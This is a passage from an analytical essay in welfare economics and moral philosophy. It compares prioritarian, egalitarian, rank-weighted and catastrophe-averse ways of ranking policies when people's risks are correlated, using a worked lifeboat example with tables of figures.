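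Adler's main objection uses the fully informed adviser, whom Fleurbaey had used to defend Dominance. Adler argues that a decision-maker should "act as you know your fully informed adviser would recommend". In his example, there are two equally likely states, and the choice between policies A and B affects Charles and Deb, while Ernie has the same well-being under both policies.

| | A, state 1 | A, state 2 | B, state 1 | B, state 2 |
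|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Deb | 10 | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| EDE if Ernie has 12 in state 1 and 100 in state 2 | 6.46 | 24.60 | 6.59 | 24.43 |
| EDE if Ernie has 5 in state 1 and 6 in state 2 | 4.55 | 5.97 | 4.65 | 5.89 |

When Ernie is at the higher levels, A has an expected EDE of 15.53 and B has 15.51. When he is at the lower levels, A has 5.26 and B has 5.27, so the ranking reverses. An adviser who knew the actual state would rank A and B the same way in both cases, because B is better in state 1 and A is better in state 2, however well off Ernie is. The decision-maker therefore knows that the adviser would disagree with one of the two rankings.

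This argument is much weaker than the one for Dominance, where the decision-maker knows what the adviser would recommend in the choice at hand. Here the decision-maker doesn't know what the adviser would recommend in either choice. Ordinary betting has the same structure. Suppose someone has tossed a coin and covered it. One bet wins $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails, and another wins $1 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Anyone who had seen the coin would take both bets or neither, while a sensible person who hasn't seen it takes the first and refuses the second. She isn't irrational, even though she knows an informed adviser would disagree with one of these decisions.

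She treats the bets differently because their stakes differ. Ernie's well-being likewise changes the stakes in the choice between A and B. It affects how much better one policy is than the other in a given state, but never which one is better. The objection therefore depends on whether someone the policies don't affect should be able to change the stakes.

A view that responds to correlation must sometimes let people unaffected by a choice make a difference to which option is better. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013) show this with a short argument in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*. Suppose a coin toss decides who lives. If Bob lives on tails, they judge it better for Ann to live on tails too, so that the two end up equal. If Bob lives on heads, they judge it better for Ann to live on heads. The choice affects only Ann, but the better option depends on which outcome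 Bob survives. Insisting that unaffected people never make a difference therefore assumes from the start that correlation doesn't matter.

### The skipper and the dead

Bob and Ernie both face risks of their own. It is harder to explain why the ranking should be influenced by someone whose well-being is certain, such as the skipper, who goes down with the boat whatever the passengers do. Including him makes the ranking depend on how good his life was. If it was short and worth 25, the lifeboat scores 46.1 and the wreckage 45.8, so the passengers should get into the lifeboat. If it was long and happy and worth 144, the lifeboat scores 66.6 and the wreckage 66.7, so they should not.

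The dead are the clearest example of people whose well-being is certain. Economists call the requirement that their levels of well-being make no difference "independence of the utilities of the dead". Ex post prioritarianism satisfies this requirement, but expected EDE prioritarianism with square roots does not, so an analyst using the latter would in principle need to know how well past generations lived.

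Leaving the dead out creates a different problem. With the happy skipper included, the wreckage ranks first. Once he has drowned and is excluded, the scores return to 53 for the lifeboat and 52 for the wreckage. So the passengers would abandon their plan when he died, even though they had known he would. Adler also asks what could justify excluding the dead while still counting living people whom the policies don't affect.

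The number of unaffected people matters as well as their well-being. Suppose the draw also gave some chance of a third survivor. If we count only the four passengers, that chance would need to be about 27% for the draw to be as good as the lifeboat. If we add a thousand bystanders, each with a well-being of 49, a chance of about 0.1% would be enough. If an analyst counted everyone who has ever lived, a correlation among a few thousand people would affect the ranking only when policies were otherwise almost equally good, and the view would rank most policies as ex post prioritarianism does.

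Fleurbaey recognised the problem and proved how deep it goes. Suppose one group takes a risk in which its members always end up equal, while everyone else is certain to keep what they have. It seems an obvious improvement if the risk raises the group's expected well-being. But combined with Dominance, this principle leads to a weighted form of utilitarianism. Compare three policies for Ann and Bob:

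- Both have 50 for certain.
- Bob has 50 for certain, while Ann has 90 on heads and 11 on tails.
- Both have 70 on heads, and both have 29 on tails.

Ann's solo gamble gives her an expected 50.5, so the principle ranks it above the certain 50. The shared gamble gives each of them an expected 49.5, so the principle ranks it below the certain 50, and therefore below Ann's solo gamble. But for anyone moderately averse to inequality, the shared gamble has the better outcome on both heads (70 each rather than 90 and 50) and tails (29 each rather than 11 and 50). By Dominance, then, the shared gamble can't be worse.

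Fleurbaey calls this a serious challenge, but offers four considerations to soften it. First, comparisons with the past may be relevant. On some EDE views, future generations can take any risks they like as long as they are sure to stay better off than their ancestors. The past matters only when bad luck might push them below that level, which resembles familiar ideas about sustainability. Second, knowing how well off unaffected people will be gives the evaluator information. If Bob is certain of 50, the evaluator knows in advance that the worse-off person will have at most 50, however well Ann's gamble goes. Third, Fleurbaey expects ignoring the dead to cause little practical trouble, because few real decisions leave the present generation unaffected. Fourth, a ranking of results doesn't by itself justify interfering, since stopping people from taking risks may leave them miserable.

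The point about information is the most promising, since it extends the reasoning about the draw. Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest a version in which Robinson Crusoe climbs a tree while Friday is on the other side of the island. Suppose only the worst-off person counts. If Friday is worse off than Robinson whether or not Robinson falls, or better off in both cases, the evaluator can ignore him. If Robinson would be better off than Friday after a safe climb but worse off after a fall, Friday's level limits how much the climb can help the worst-off person. This is a fair reply for such a view, but it is weaker for the square-root view, on which Friday's level can matter even if he is always the better off of the two, as the happy skipper's does.

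### Views that can ignore how well the dead lived

Fleurbaey and Zuber then ask which EDE views are independent of the well-being of people who are unaffected and face no risk. They keep versions of Fleurbaey's three conditions and again assume that the ranking is impartial and makes no sudden jumps. Only utilitarianism and one other kind of view remain. The other kind rescales each person's well-being, multiplies the results together, and takes the nth root for n people. The simplest example is the geometric mean, which is the EDE of a prioritarian who adds up the logarithms of people's well-being.

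The geometric mean multiplies people's well-being levels, so an unaffected person contributes the same factor to every outcome and can't change the ranking. If the skipper is included, for example, each score contains the fifth root of his well-being. The geometric mean still responds to correlation, since its scores in the boat example are 45, 47 and 53.

The escape limits how much priority a view can give to the worse off. If well-being can take any positive value, no view of this kind can give them more priority than the geometric mean does. On Atkinson's scale, where the square root has degree 1/2 and the logarithm has degree 1, a product view can exceed degree 1 only if well-being stays within a narrow range. It can exceed degree 2, for example, only if the best possible life is less than twice as good as the worst. The figures in the boat example, 81 and 25, are too far apart for that.

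The other limit is that the ranking still depends on whether the skipper is counted, even though it doesn't depend on how happy he is. With four people in the calculation, the geometric mean makes the lifeboat as good as giving every passenger 53 for certain. Including the skipper lowers that figure to 51.4, so the wreckage, at 52, now ranks higher. A regulator would no longer need to know how well past generations lived, but would still have to decide how many of them to count.

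Taking the same root whatever the group's size would remove this dependence on numbers. But the view would then rank shared risks by expected well-being only in groups of one particular size. If it takes no root, it ranks the risks that a person takes alone by expected well-being, but overvalues shared gambles. On the boat, it would rank the lifeboat above a guaranteed 68 for everyone, even though the lifeboat gives each passenger an expected well-being of only 53.

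### Later work on the conflict

Fleurbaey's original argument assumed that the value of an outcome depends only on how people end up. *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber, 2015) drops this assumption, so that an outcome can be better because the losers had a fair chance, but the conflict remains. Suppose the ranking ignores unaffected people who face no risk, including about whether they exist, and follows expected well-being whenever everyone is certain to end up equally well off. Under the paper's other conditions, it then takes account only of inequality in people's prospects, not of inequality in how they actually end up.

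*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) combines a weak dominance condition over states with another over individuals, and derives a function that is additively separable across both. Such a function ignores correlation, so a defender of the EDE view who keeps Dominance over states has to reject the condition over individuals.

*Universal social welfare orderings and risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2025) still includes the EDE among its ways of reconciling fairness with risk, but in a more general form. If society doesn't have to follow people's expected well-being, it can rank policies by the expected value of any utility function applied to the EDE. The function chosen determines which way the view responds to correlation. Applying the square root to the boat's EDEs brings back ex post prioritarianism and the three-way tie. Applying the logarithm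 puts the draw first, the rafts second and the lifeboat last.

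## Which egalitarian and rank-weighted views respond to correlation?

Prioritarians care how well off each person is, while egalitarians also care how people compare with one another. The simplest formula for this is a rank-weighted view, which lines people up from worst off to best off and attaches a fixed weight to each place in the line, with larger weights nearer the bottom. For four people, let the weights be 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. They come from the Gini index, the usual measure of income inequality, and the resulting score equals average well-being minus half the average gap between two people picked at random. (The picks are independent, so both can fall on the same person.) When two passengers have 25 and two have 81, the score is

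(7 × 25 + 5 × 25 + 3 × 81 + 1 × 81)/16 = 39.

Each person's weight depends on how well off the others are, so this score isn't a sum of terms that each depend on only one person's welfare. Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, gives an example with three people, where the worst off gets a weight of 5/9, the next 3/9 and the best off 1/9. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone at 100 can give up 16 to raise someone at 50 by 4. If the third person is at 0, the transfer lowers the score from 27.8 to 27.3. If the third person is at 75, the person at 50 is the worst off, and the transfer raises the score from 63.9 to 64.3.

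The ex ante rank-weighted view does not respond to correlation, because it applies its weights to people's expected well-being. This view was Adler's example of a function that satisfies Decomposability but not Policy Separability. Each of the four passengers has an expected well-being of 53 under the draw, the rafts and the lifeboat, so all three policies score 53. The theorem about sums does not apply here, because the theorem covers only views that value whole outcomes and then average those values.

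The ex post rank-weighted view scores each possible outcome and averages the scores.

| Number of deaths | Rank-weighted score | Loss from the latest death |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | |
| 1 | 56.5 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 39 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 3.5 |

The draw scores 39 and the lifeboat scores (81 + 25)/2 = 53. For the rafts, the average is

(81 + 4 × 56.5 + 6 × 39 + 4 × 28.5 + 25)/16 = 42.5.

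If everyone has the same level of well-being, the rank-weighted score equals that level, so the score is already an EDE. As Adler points out, this view therefore has no separate "expected EDE" version. It satisfies Fleurbaey's three conditions without modification.

### Places in the line

Correlation changes the expected outcome at each rank, from worst-off to best-off, even when each passenger's own expected outcome stays the same. In the draw, the worst-off passenger always has 25, whoever that is. On the lifeboat, the worst-off passenger has 81 half the time, when nobody dies.

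| Expected well-being of | Draw | Rafts | Lifeboat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst off | 25 | 28.5 | 53 |
| Second worst off | 25 | 42.5 | 53 |
| Second best off | 81 | 63.5 | 53 |
| Best off | 81 | 77.5 | 53 |

Applying the four weights to these columns gives 39, 42.5 and 53 again. Any weights that decrease from the worst-off passenger to the best-off would give the same order, because the worst-off passenger expects most on the lifeboat and least in the draw. The same is true of the combined expectations of the worst-off two (106, 71 and 50) and the worst-off three (159, 134.5 and 131).

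With the Gini weights, only the correlations between pairs matter, because the score depends on gaps between two people at a time. Ann and Bob differ when exactly one of them dies, which has a probability of 2/3 in the draw, 1/2 on the rafts and 0 on the lifeboat. The coin tosses that always produce an even number of deaths leave every pair uncorrelated, so they score 42.5, the same as the rafts.

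Correlation between people's luck can raise a rank-weighted score even when it doesn't make everyone equal. In an example of Adler's with weights of 3, 2 and 1 from worst off to best off, Cady always has 10, Arif has an even chance of 90 or 40, and Bev has an even chance of 80 or 50. The policy's expected score is 220 if Arif and Bev do well or badly together, and 205 if one does well when the other does badly. The first score is higher because Arif and Bev end up 10 apart instead of 40.

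But the ex post rank-weighted view responds to correlation only when luck can change who is worse off than whom. Suppose Ann has an even chance of 81 or 25 and Bob an even chance of 144 or 100. Ann is worse off than Bob whatever happens, so her weight is always 3/4 and his is always 1/4. The score is therefore a fixed weighted sum of their expected values, which is 70.25 whether they are lucky together or exactly one of them is lucky. Expected EDE prioritarianism with square roots gives 83.25 in the first case and 81.25 in the second.

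### Maximin, leximin and sufficientism

Maximin, the extreme rank-weighted view, puts all the weight on the worst-off person. Applied to expected well-being, it ties the three policies at 53. Expected maximin, which applies it to final outcomes and then averages, gives 25 for the draw, 28.5 for the rafts and 53 for the lifeboat. Each score is 25 plus 56 times the chance that nobody dies, which is 0, 1/16 and 1/2 respectively. Unlike the Gini rule, expected maximin ranks the even-number coin tosses (32) above the rafts (28.5), because the tosses double the chance that everyone survives.

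This isn't really a preference for sharing a common fate. Suppose that when the lifeboat gets into trouble, throwing one randomly chosen passenger overboard would save the other three. Under expected maximin, saving them would be no improvement, because the worst-off passenger has 25 either way.

Leximin corrects this by turning to the second-worst-off person when the worst off are tied, then to the third, and so on. No numerical score for outcomes can represent this ranking, so there are no leximin scores to average. Adler describes a version, which he credits to Fleurbaey, that calculates the expected well-being at each rank, from worst off to best off, and applies leximin to the results. In the boat case, this version compares the columns of the table above from the top down. It ranks the lifeboat first, then the rafts, then the draw, and saving three passengers while losing one is now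 better than losing all four. Ex ante leximin compares each passenger's own expected well-being, which is 53 for all of them under every option, so it is indifferent.

Adler's objection about the fully informed adviser applies to ex post leximin as well as to expected EDE prioritarianism, but he accepts that it doesn't apply to ex post rank-weighted views. On those views, unaffected people can change the ranking of outcomes even when there is no risk, as in Bovens's transfer example, so the adviser's recommendation would also depend on them.

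Sufficientism gives absolute priority to people below a threshold of well-being. The version Adler discusses works like prioritarianism below the threshold and like utilitarianism above it. It ranks outcomes using two scores. The first sums everyone's transformed well-being, treating anyone above the threshold as if they were exactly at it. The second is used only to break ties in the first, and it sums untransformed well-being, treating anyone below the threshold as if they were at it.

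Like leximin, this ranking has no single numerical representation, but its ex post version ignores correlation. Each of its two scores is a sum of one term per person, so the expected value of each score depends only on individual prospects. With a threshold of 64 and square roots, a survivor adds 8 to the first score and a victim adds 5, which gives an expected total of 26 under all three policies. A survivor adds 81 to the second score and a victim adds 64, which gives an expected total of 290 under all three. The ex ante version also ranks the three policies equally, because it uses only expected well-being. A planner who instead wanted to maximise the chance that everybody has enough would care about correlation and would choose the lifeboat.

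### The egalitarian case for a common fate

On the lifeboat, all passengers always end up equally well off, whereas the draw always leaves two people dead and two alive purely by luck. Anyone who thinks such inequality is bad in itself therefore has a reason to prefer the lifeboat, even though it gives nobody a better chance of survival.

In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2018) show that correlation can reverse a choice between two options. A parent of two children must move to the city or to a suburb. Each child has a 50% chance of developing a disability. A healthy child will have a well-being of 60 in the city and 70 in the suburb. A disabled child will have 39 in the city, which has better medical facilities, and 30 in the suburb. Each child's expected well-being is therefore 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb.

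If both children will be healthy or both disabled, the suburb is slightly better for each of them in expectation and creates no inequality, so the parent should choose it. If exactly one child will be disabled, the suburb always leaves one at 70 and the other at 30, while the city leaves them at 60 and 39. With illustrative EDEs of 45 for the suburb and 47 for the city, the parent should now choose the city. The standard prioritarian views must recommend the same choice in both cases. Ex ante prioritarianism favors the suburb and, with enough priority for the worse off, ex post prioritarianism favors the city.

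Otsuka and Voorhoeve give two reasons for the switch. The first is that when one child will be disabled, the children have competing claims, because the city would be better for one and the suburb for the other. When their fates are tied together, their interests never conflict. This explains why a parent should choose differently in the two situations, but it doesn't show which situation is better to be in. The second reason is that separate fates produce unfair inequality that shared fates avoid, which supports ranking the lifeboat above the draw.

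Derek Parfit thought that egalitarians should care much less about correlation than they suppose. In *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), he imagines that Tom and Ted will either both be badly off or both be well off, with even chances. One act would leave them both at 20 or both at 80, and another would leave them both at 10 or both at 91. The second act gives each a higher expected level, 50.5 instead of 50, and neither act creates inequality between them. But most other people are at 50, and the second act would take Tom and Ted further from that level. Parfit concludes that most egalitarians would choose the first act, as they would if one of the two were going to be well off and the other badly off.

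His point holds for the Gini rule. If Tom and Ted are the only people, the rule ranks the second act higher. Adding one other person, at 50, reverses the ranking, with 43.3 for the first act and 41.3 for the second. The boat case is similar. If we count only the passengers, the draw would need an 80% chance of a third survivor to be as good as the lifeboat. With a thousand bystanders at 53, a 0.4% chance would be enough, because most of the inequality is then between passengers and bystanders, and a shared fate doesn't reduce it.

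Voorhoeve's *Why Health-Related Inequalities Matter and which Ones Do* describes his egalitarianism as condemning unchosen inequality between any people, at any time and place. This rules out the reply, open to other egalitarians, that only inequality among the passengers matters. On that view, Parfit is right about small groups, and common fate matters a lot only when the people who share it are a large part of the population.

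### Fair chances are a different concern

In a well-known example from 1967, the economist Peter Diamond compared tossing a coin for a benefit with simply giving it to one of two people. The final distribution is the same either way, but the coin seems fairer because it gives both people a chance. Bovens quotes Diamond's explanation that "society is also interested in the process of choice". (John Broome answers that the unfairness of having no chance is itself part of the outcome.)

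This example doesn't test sensitivity to correlation, though it can look like it does because it also involves two people with opposite luck. On the boat, the equivalent choice is between drawing for the two seats and giving them to Ann and Bob. The draw raises Ann's chance of death from 0 to 1/2 and lowers Cleo's from 1 to 1/2. A view can therefore prefer the draw and still satisfy Anteriority, which only applies when everyone's prospect is the same under both policies. A test for correlation has to keep individual chances fixed, as in the comparison between the draw and the lifeboat.

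The two rank-weighted views show that a view can be sensitive to fair chances without being sensitive to correlation, and vice versa. The ex ante view ranks the draw above favouring Ann and Bob, by 53 to 39, but ranks the draw and the lifeboat equally. The ex post view gives both the draw and favouring Ann and Bob 39, because two people die in either case, but it ranks the lifeboat above the draw.

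### Combining the two

Many people will want to use both the ex ante and ex post scores. In *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) proposed averaging them. Equal weights give the following results.

| | Ex post score | Ex ante score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats go to Ann and Bob | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Draw | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Rafts | 42.5 | 53 | 47.75 |
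| Lifeboat | 53 | 53 | 53 |

Only the ex post half responds to correlation, so the lifeboat's lead over the draw shrinks from 14 to 7. The lifeboat would still lead as long as the ex post score had any weight.

In *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities*, Gajdos and Maurin (2004) derive something close to an average from more basic conditions. One is that a policy is better than another if every person's prospect is at least as good, the distribution in every state is at least as good, and at least one of these prospects or distributions is strictly better. Another implies that if everyone is certain to end up equal, society should rank policies as it would rank prospects for one person. Their paper is about incomes, but the reasoning also works for well-being. Suppose that society judges prospects by expected well-being and distributions by the Gini weights.

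A guarantee of 53 for everyone is better than the draw, because each passenger expects 53 either way and the guarantee always gives a better distribution, with a score of 53 instead of 39. The lifeboat is as good as the guarantee, because everyone on it ends up equal and expects 53. The lifeboat is therefore better than the draw.

The draw is better than a guarantee of 39 for everyone, because the distributions are equally good but every passenger expects 53 in the draw. The guarantee of 39 is as good as giving the seats to Ann and Bob, since neither involves any risk and both score 39. The draw is therefore better than giving the seats to Ann and Bob. Neither pure view is consistent with both arguments, because the draw is no worse than a guaranteed 53 on the ex ante view and no better than a guaranteed 39 on the ex post view.

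With further assumptions, including that multiplying all incomes by the same amount never changes the ranking, Gajdos and Maurin prove that a policy's value lies strictly between its ex ante and ex post scores whenever these differ. The value can be a weighted average whose weights vary from policy to policy, so the bounds alone don't determine how the rafts compare with the draw. Hayashi and Lombardi (2016), in *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, cite earlier proofs that the two scores always agree only under utilitarianism, so non-utilitarians can't avoid choosing a compromise by requiring agreement.

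In *An Inequality Measure for Stochastic Allocations*, Chew and Sagi (2012) add a term for correlations between people directly to a rank-weighted view. Their measure can also rank a guaranteed equal outcome above a shared gamble with the same expected value, whereas the averages above rate a guaranteed 53 and the lifeboat as equally good. Bovens reports that they have in mind a mother dividing a good between two children. Her first choice is to give each child half for certain. Failing that, she wants both children to receive the same amount in every state, to avoid envy and conflict. If neither is possible, she prefers tossing a coin to favouring one child for sure.

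### Bovens's four concerns

Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, treats the choice between these views as a matter of how much weight a policy analyst gives to different concerns. He calls this the Distribution View. In his main example, three people eat an unregulated food, such as raw milk or eggs, and there are three equally likely states. With correlated risk, all three people die in one state and nobody dies in the other two. With anti-correlated risk, exactly one person dies in each state, a different one each time. With focused risk, the same person dies in every state, which simplifies a risk that falls mostly on the elderly. Regulation would save everyone, but it would make each person worse off by a third of the difference between health and death.

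Average expected well-being is the same in all four cases, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Bovens identifies four concerns that might lead an analyst to prefer one case to another.

| Concern | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Unequal outcomes | Regulation and correlated risk above anti-correlated and focused risk |
| Catastrophes | Regulation, anti-correlated and focused risk above correlated risk |
| Unequal expectations | Regulation, correlated and anti-correlated risk above focused risk |
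| Risk to individuals | Regulation and focused risk above correlated and anti-correlated risk |

Only the first two concerns distinguish correlated from anti-correlated risk, and they do so in opposite directions. Diamond's concern, unequal expectations, depends only on individual prospects. The last concern is how much each person's own well-being might vary, so it also depends only on individual prospects.

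Bovens measures each concern by an average that gives more weight to low values, such as the square of the average square root. Applying it to the distribution within each outcome gives the expected EDEs of 49 for the draw, 50 for the rafts and 53 for the lifeboat. To measure aversion to catastrophe, he instead applies it to the group's average well-being across states. The draw then scores 53, because the group's average is 53 in every state, while the rafts score 52 and the lifeboat scores 49.

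An analyst with both concerns finds the EDE of each outcome and applies the second average to the results. If the two concerns are equally strong, they cancel out exactly, and all three policies score 49. This is the tie that comes from applying the square root to the EDEs, so ex post prioritarianism can be seen as balancing a dislike of unequal outcomes against an equal dislike of collective risk. If one concern is stronger than the other, correlation matters again.

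Bovens doesn't think there is one right balance. If contaminated food kills people, he suggests, an analyst may care most about avoiding a catastrophe. If it leaves them with ruinous medical bills, she may care most about the inequality between those who have to pay and those who don't. This is plausible, but death creates an even larger inequality, so his suggestion needs an explanation of why that inequality should matter less. The model lets an analyst apply her concerns consistently, but she needs a separate argument for which concerns to have.

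### Levelling down under risk

The best-known objection to egalitarianism is the levelling-down objection. If some people can see and others are blind, blinding the sighted would remove the inequality. Parfit finds it hard to believe that this would be better in any way, and says the objection has considerable force, though he doesn't consider it decisive. A preference for common fate is open to the same objection. When the lifeboat sinks, two people die who would have lived if there had been a draw, and their deaths don't benefit the other two.

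Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept that levelling down is better in one respect, because it removes unfairness, but not that it is better overall. Voorhoeve gives the example of two patients who need a kidney when only one is available. Saving one patient is far better than letting both die, although it is unfair to the one who dies. A second kidney would be good both because it would save a life and because it would remove the unfairness.

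His example can be extended to risk. Suppose that either a second kidney will turn up or the first will prove unusable, with equal probability. Compared with one certain death, this gamble is equally likely to prevent a death or add one, so the expected number of deaths is unchanged. But there is no unfairness between the patients in either case. Preferring this gamble doesn't mean sacrificing lives for equality on average, because it levels up as often as it levels down.

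The objection is harder to answer when the common fate is worse for everyone in expectation. An ex post egalitarian who uses the Gini weights assigns the draw a value of 39 and would prefer the lifeboat as long as its chance of sinking was below 75%. They would therefore accept a rise in each passenger's chance of death from 50% to almost 75% to make the outcome equal. With square-root EDEs, the lifeboat is preferred only if its chance of sinking is below about 57%. Under expected maximin, the lifeboat is better if there is any chance that all four survive.

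Prioritarians are not well placed to press this point. Segall (2015) argues in *In defense of priority and equality* that they too must sometimes recommend what is better for nobody, and so can't use the levelling-down objection against egalitarians. Ex post prioritarianism, for example, ranks the wreckage above the lifeboat, although every passenger expects less from it. Parfit's defence is that an option can be worse for everyone in expectation and still turn out better for some people, who may be the worst off. A lifeboat with a 70% chance of sinking is also worse for everyone in expectation, but would save the two losers of the draw if it floated. But prioritarians accept worse expectations to help people who would otherwise be badly off. An ex post egalitarian may accept them partly because, if everyone dies, no victim is worse off than a survivor. That reason is much closer to the levelling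 down that people find objectionable.

Egalitarians can reduce the problem by giving some weight to fair chances. Voorhoeve holds that the kidney case is less unfair if both patients have an equal chance, so on his view the draw already removes part of the unfairness. If we average the ex ante and ex post scores equally, the draw is worth 46, and the lifeboat is better only if its chance of sinking is below 62.5%. Parfit's point about other people reduces the problem much further. With a thousand bystanders at 53, each passenger's chance of death could rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point, even under the pure ex post Gini view.

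## Is one shared disaster worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths?

Egalitarian views rank the lifeboat first because everyone on it ends up equally well off. Many people have the opposite reaction: an accident that kills four people at once seems worse to them than four accidents that kill one person each. This attitude is called catastrophe aversion, and Adler and colleagues report that several government agencies build it into their practice. (Whether the public shares it is less clear. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, review the studies and find more evidence against it than for it.)

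Suppose the people at risk are alike and we rank policies by the expected value of their outcomes. Then the number of deaths is the only feature of an outcome that can affect the ranking. Let v(d) be the value of an outcome with d deaths. The draw is worth v(2), the lifeboat is worth the average of v(0) and v(4), and the rafts are worth an average of all five values. Which of the three is best depends on whether each further death lowers v by more or by less than the one before.

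| Shape of v | Loss from each further death | Ranking | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Constant | All three tie | Utilitarianism, ex post prioritarianism |
| Convex | Shrinking | Lifeboat, rafts, draw | Expected EDE prioritarianism, ex post Gini |
| Concave | Growing | Draw, rafts, lifeboat | Catastrophe-averse views |

To see why, suppose exactly two people will die. If we shift a little probability away from two deaths, half to one death and half to three, the expected number of deaths stays the same. The value rises if v is convex, because v(1) + v(3) is then more than 2v(2), and falls if v is concave. Enough small shifts of this kind turn the draw into the rafts, and the rafts into the lifeboat.

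Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, gave the first formal definition of catastrophe aversion, which is slightly weaker than the one used below. It compares only gambles in which either a fixed number of people die or nobody does. If two such gambles have the same expected number of deaths, a catastrophe-averse planner prefers the one with fewer possible deaths. Suppose a planner counts the first death as a loss of 10, the second as 30, the third as 25 and the fourth as 30. The average loss per death keeps rising, from 10 to about 24, so this planner meets Keeney's definition. But two certain deaths are a loss of 40, while an even chance of one death or three is an expected loss of 37.5, so the planner prefers the gamble even though it could kill more people. Adler and colleagues therefore also define a global version, which requires the planner to dislike any change that spreads out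 the possible number of deaths without changing the expected number. If people are alike and the planner maximizes expected value, this means v must be concave. "Catastrophe aversion" below refers to this global version.

### Catastrophe-averse utilitarianism

A utilitarian can be catastrophe-averse. Adler and colleagues describe a view that adds up everyone's well-being in each outcome, applies an increasing function h to the total, and takes the expected value of the result. If h is concave, the view is catastrophe-averse whenever people are alike. The following calculation for the boat uses the square root as h.

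| Number of deaths | Total well-being | Square root of total | Loss from the latest death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 324 | 18.00 | |
| 1 | 268 | 16.37 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 212 | 14.56 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 156 | 12.49 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 100 | 10.00 | 2.49 |

The draw scores 14.56, the rafts 14.43 and the lifeboat 14.00. Bovens's measure of aversion to catastrophe gives the same order, and the egalitarian order is the reverse. Ex post prioritarianism uses the same square root but ties all three, because it takes the root of each person's well-being before adding. The view scored here takes the root after adding, so it gives no priority to the worse off. If there is no risk, it ranks outcomes exactly as utilitarianism does.

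Prioritarians can do the same with their own total. Taking its square root gives 5.29 for the draw, 5.28 for the rafts and 5.24 for the lifeboat.

An example from Adler and colleagues shows how this affects the value of saving one person. Joe, Jane and Sally each have a well-being of 10 if they live and 5 if they die. In a state with probability 1/4, Joe will die unless a policy saves him. The view takes the logarithm of total well-being. If Jane and Sally also die in that state, saving Joe raises the total from 15 to 20, which is worth ¼ × (ln 20 − ln 15), or about 0.072. If they survive, saving him raises the total from 25 to 30, which is worth about 0.046. The policy does the same for Joe in both cases, but a regulator with this view would value it over 50% more if Jane and Sally also die. The regulator therefore couldn't put a price on reducing Joe's risk without knowing about theirs.

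The view can also favor an option with more expected deaths. It ranks the draw above any lifeboat with more than a 43% chance of sinking. At 45%, every passenger is safer in the lifeboat, and the expected number of deaths is 1.8 instead of 2, but the view still ranks the draw higher. It also ranks the wreckage, where all four passengers survive at a level of 52, above the original lifeboat, where each has an expected level of 53. This last ranking violates Fleurbaey's Pareto for equal risk, which ex post prioritarianism also violates.

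Repeating the choice makes the extra deaths harder to defend. Suppose a thousand such boats sink, each with a lifeboat that has a 45% chance of sinking, independently of the others. Always holding the draw kills exactly 2,000 people. Always using the lifeboat kills about 1,800, and the total is very unlikely to come within a hundred of 2,000. Someone who applied the square root once, to the total for all the boats, would choose the lifeboats, but someone who applied it to each boat separately would choose the draws. A catastrophe-averse regulator therefore has to decide what counts as one disaster, and evaluating accidents one at a time leads to more deaths in the long run.

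Including everyone else in the total also weakens the preference, because four deaths then cover only a short, almost straight stretch of the curve. With a thousand bystanders at 53, the lifeboat is better than the draw whenever its chance of sinking is below 49.97%. So a concave function of a whole country's well-being makes little difference to how a regulator should treat air crashes or dam failures. It matters for disasters that could kill a large share of the population, although some of those would also prevent later generations from existing, which is a separate reason to fear them.

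Since bystanders can change the ranking, Adler's objection about the fully informed adviser applies here too. An exponential curve would avoid part of the problem, because any person's well-being that is certain would then multiply every score by the same factor and could not affect the ranking.

### Weighting probabilities instead

A view can also be cautious about shared disasters without applying a curved function to the value of outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility instead changes how probabilities count. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, she argues that someone who wants to do the most good with a sum of money can have good reason to divide it between organisations, because this avoids risk.

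*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) introduces the theory by rewriting ordinary expected utility as the worst possible result plus each possible improvement on it, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. On the lifeboat, the worst total is 100 and there is a 1/2 chance of gaining another 224, which gives 100 + ½ × 224 = 212. Buchak's theory applies a function r to each of these probabilities before multiplying. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) describes r as turning probabilities into decision weights. For someone who avoids risk, r is convex, so uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability.

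Let r(p) be p². The lifeboat is then worth 100 + ¼ × 224 = 156, and the draw is worth 212 because it guarantees that total. On the rafts, the chances of at most three, two, one and zero deaths are 15/16, 11/16, 5/16 and 1/16. Each death avoided adds 56, weighted by the square of the corresponding chance, so the rafts are worth about 181. This ranking matches that of catastrophe-averse utilitarianism, but every death still lowers the value of an outcome by 56.

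Squaring the probabilities gives the average result of running a policy twice, independently, and keeping the worse result. This makes it easy to compare the two kinds of caution in the case of the drivers and the village below the dam. The table also includes one certain death, and uses the square of the death toll as a simple example of a penalty that grows with each death.

| | One certain death | A thousand drivers | The village |
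|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected deaths in the worse of two runs | 1 | 1.52 | 2.00 |
| Expected square of the death toll | 1 | 2.00 | 1,000 |

With squared probabilities, the village's risk can never count as more than twice its expected deaths. The same limit would apply to a city of a million people with a one-in-a-million chance of destruction. The penalty on the squared toll has no limit, and would make the city's risk a million times as bad as one certain death. Someone who thinks a disaster's badness grows faster than its death toll therefore needs a curved function of deaths. Risk-weighting suits someone who thinks a planner should be cautious about chance itself. It also makes bystanders with certain well-being irrelevant, since they add the same amount to every total.

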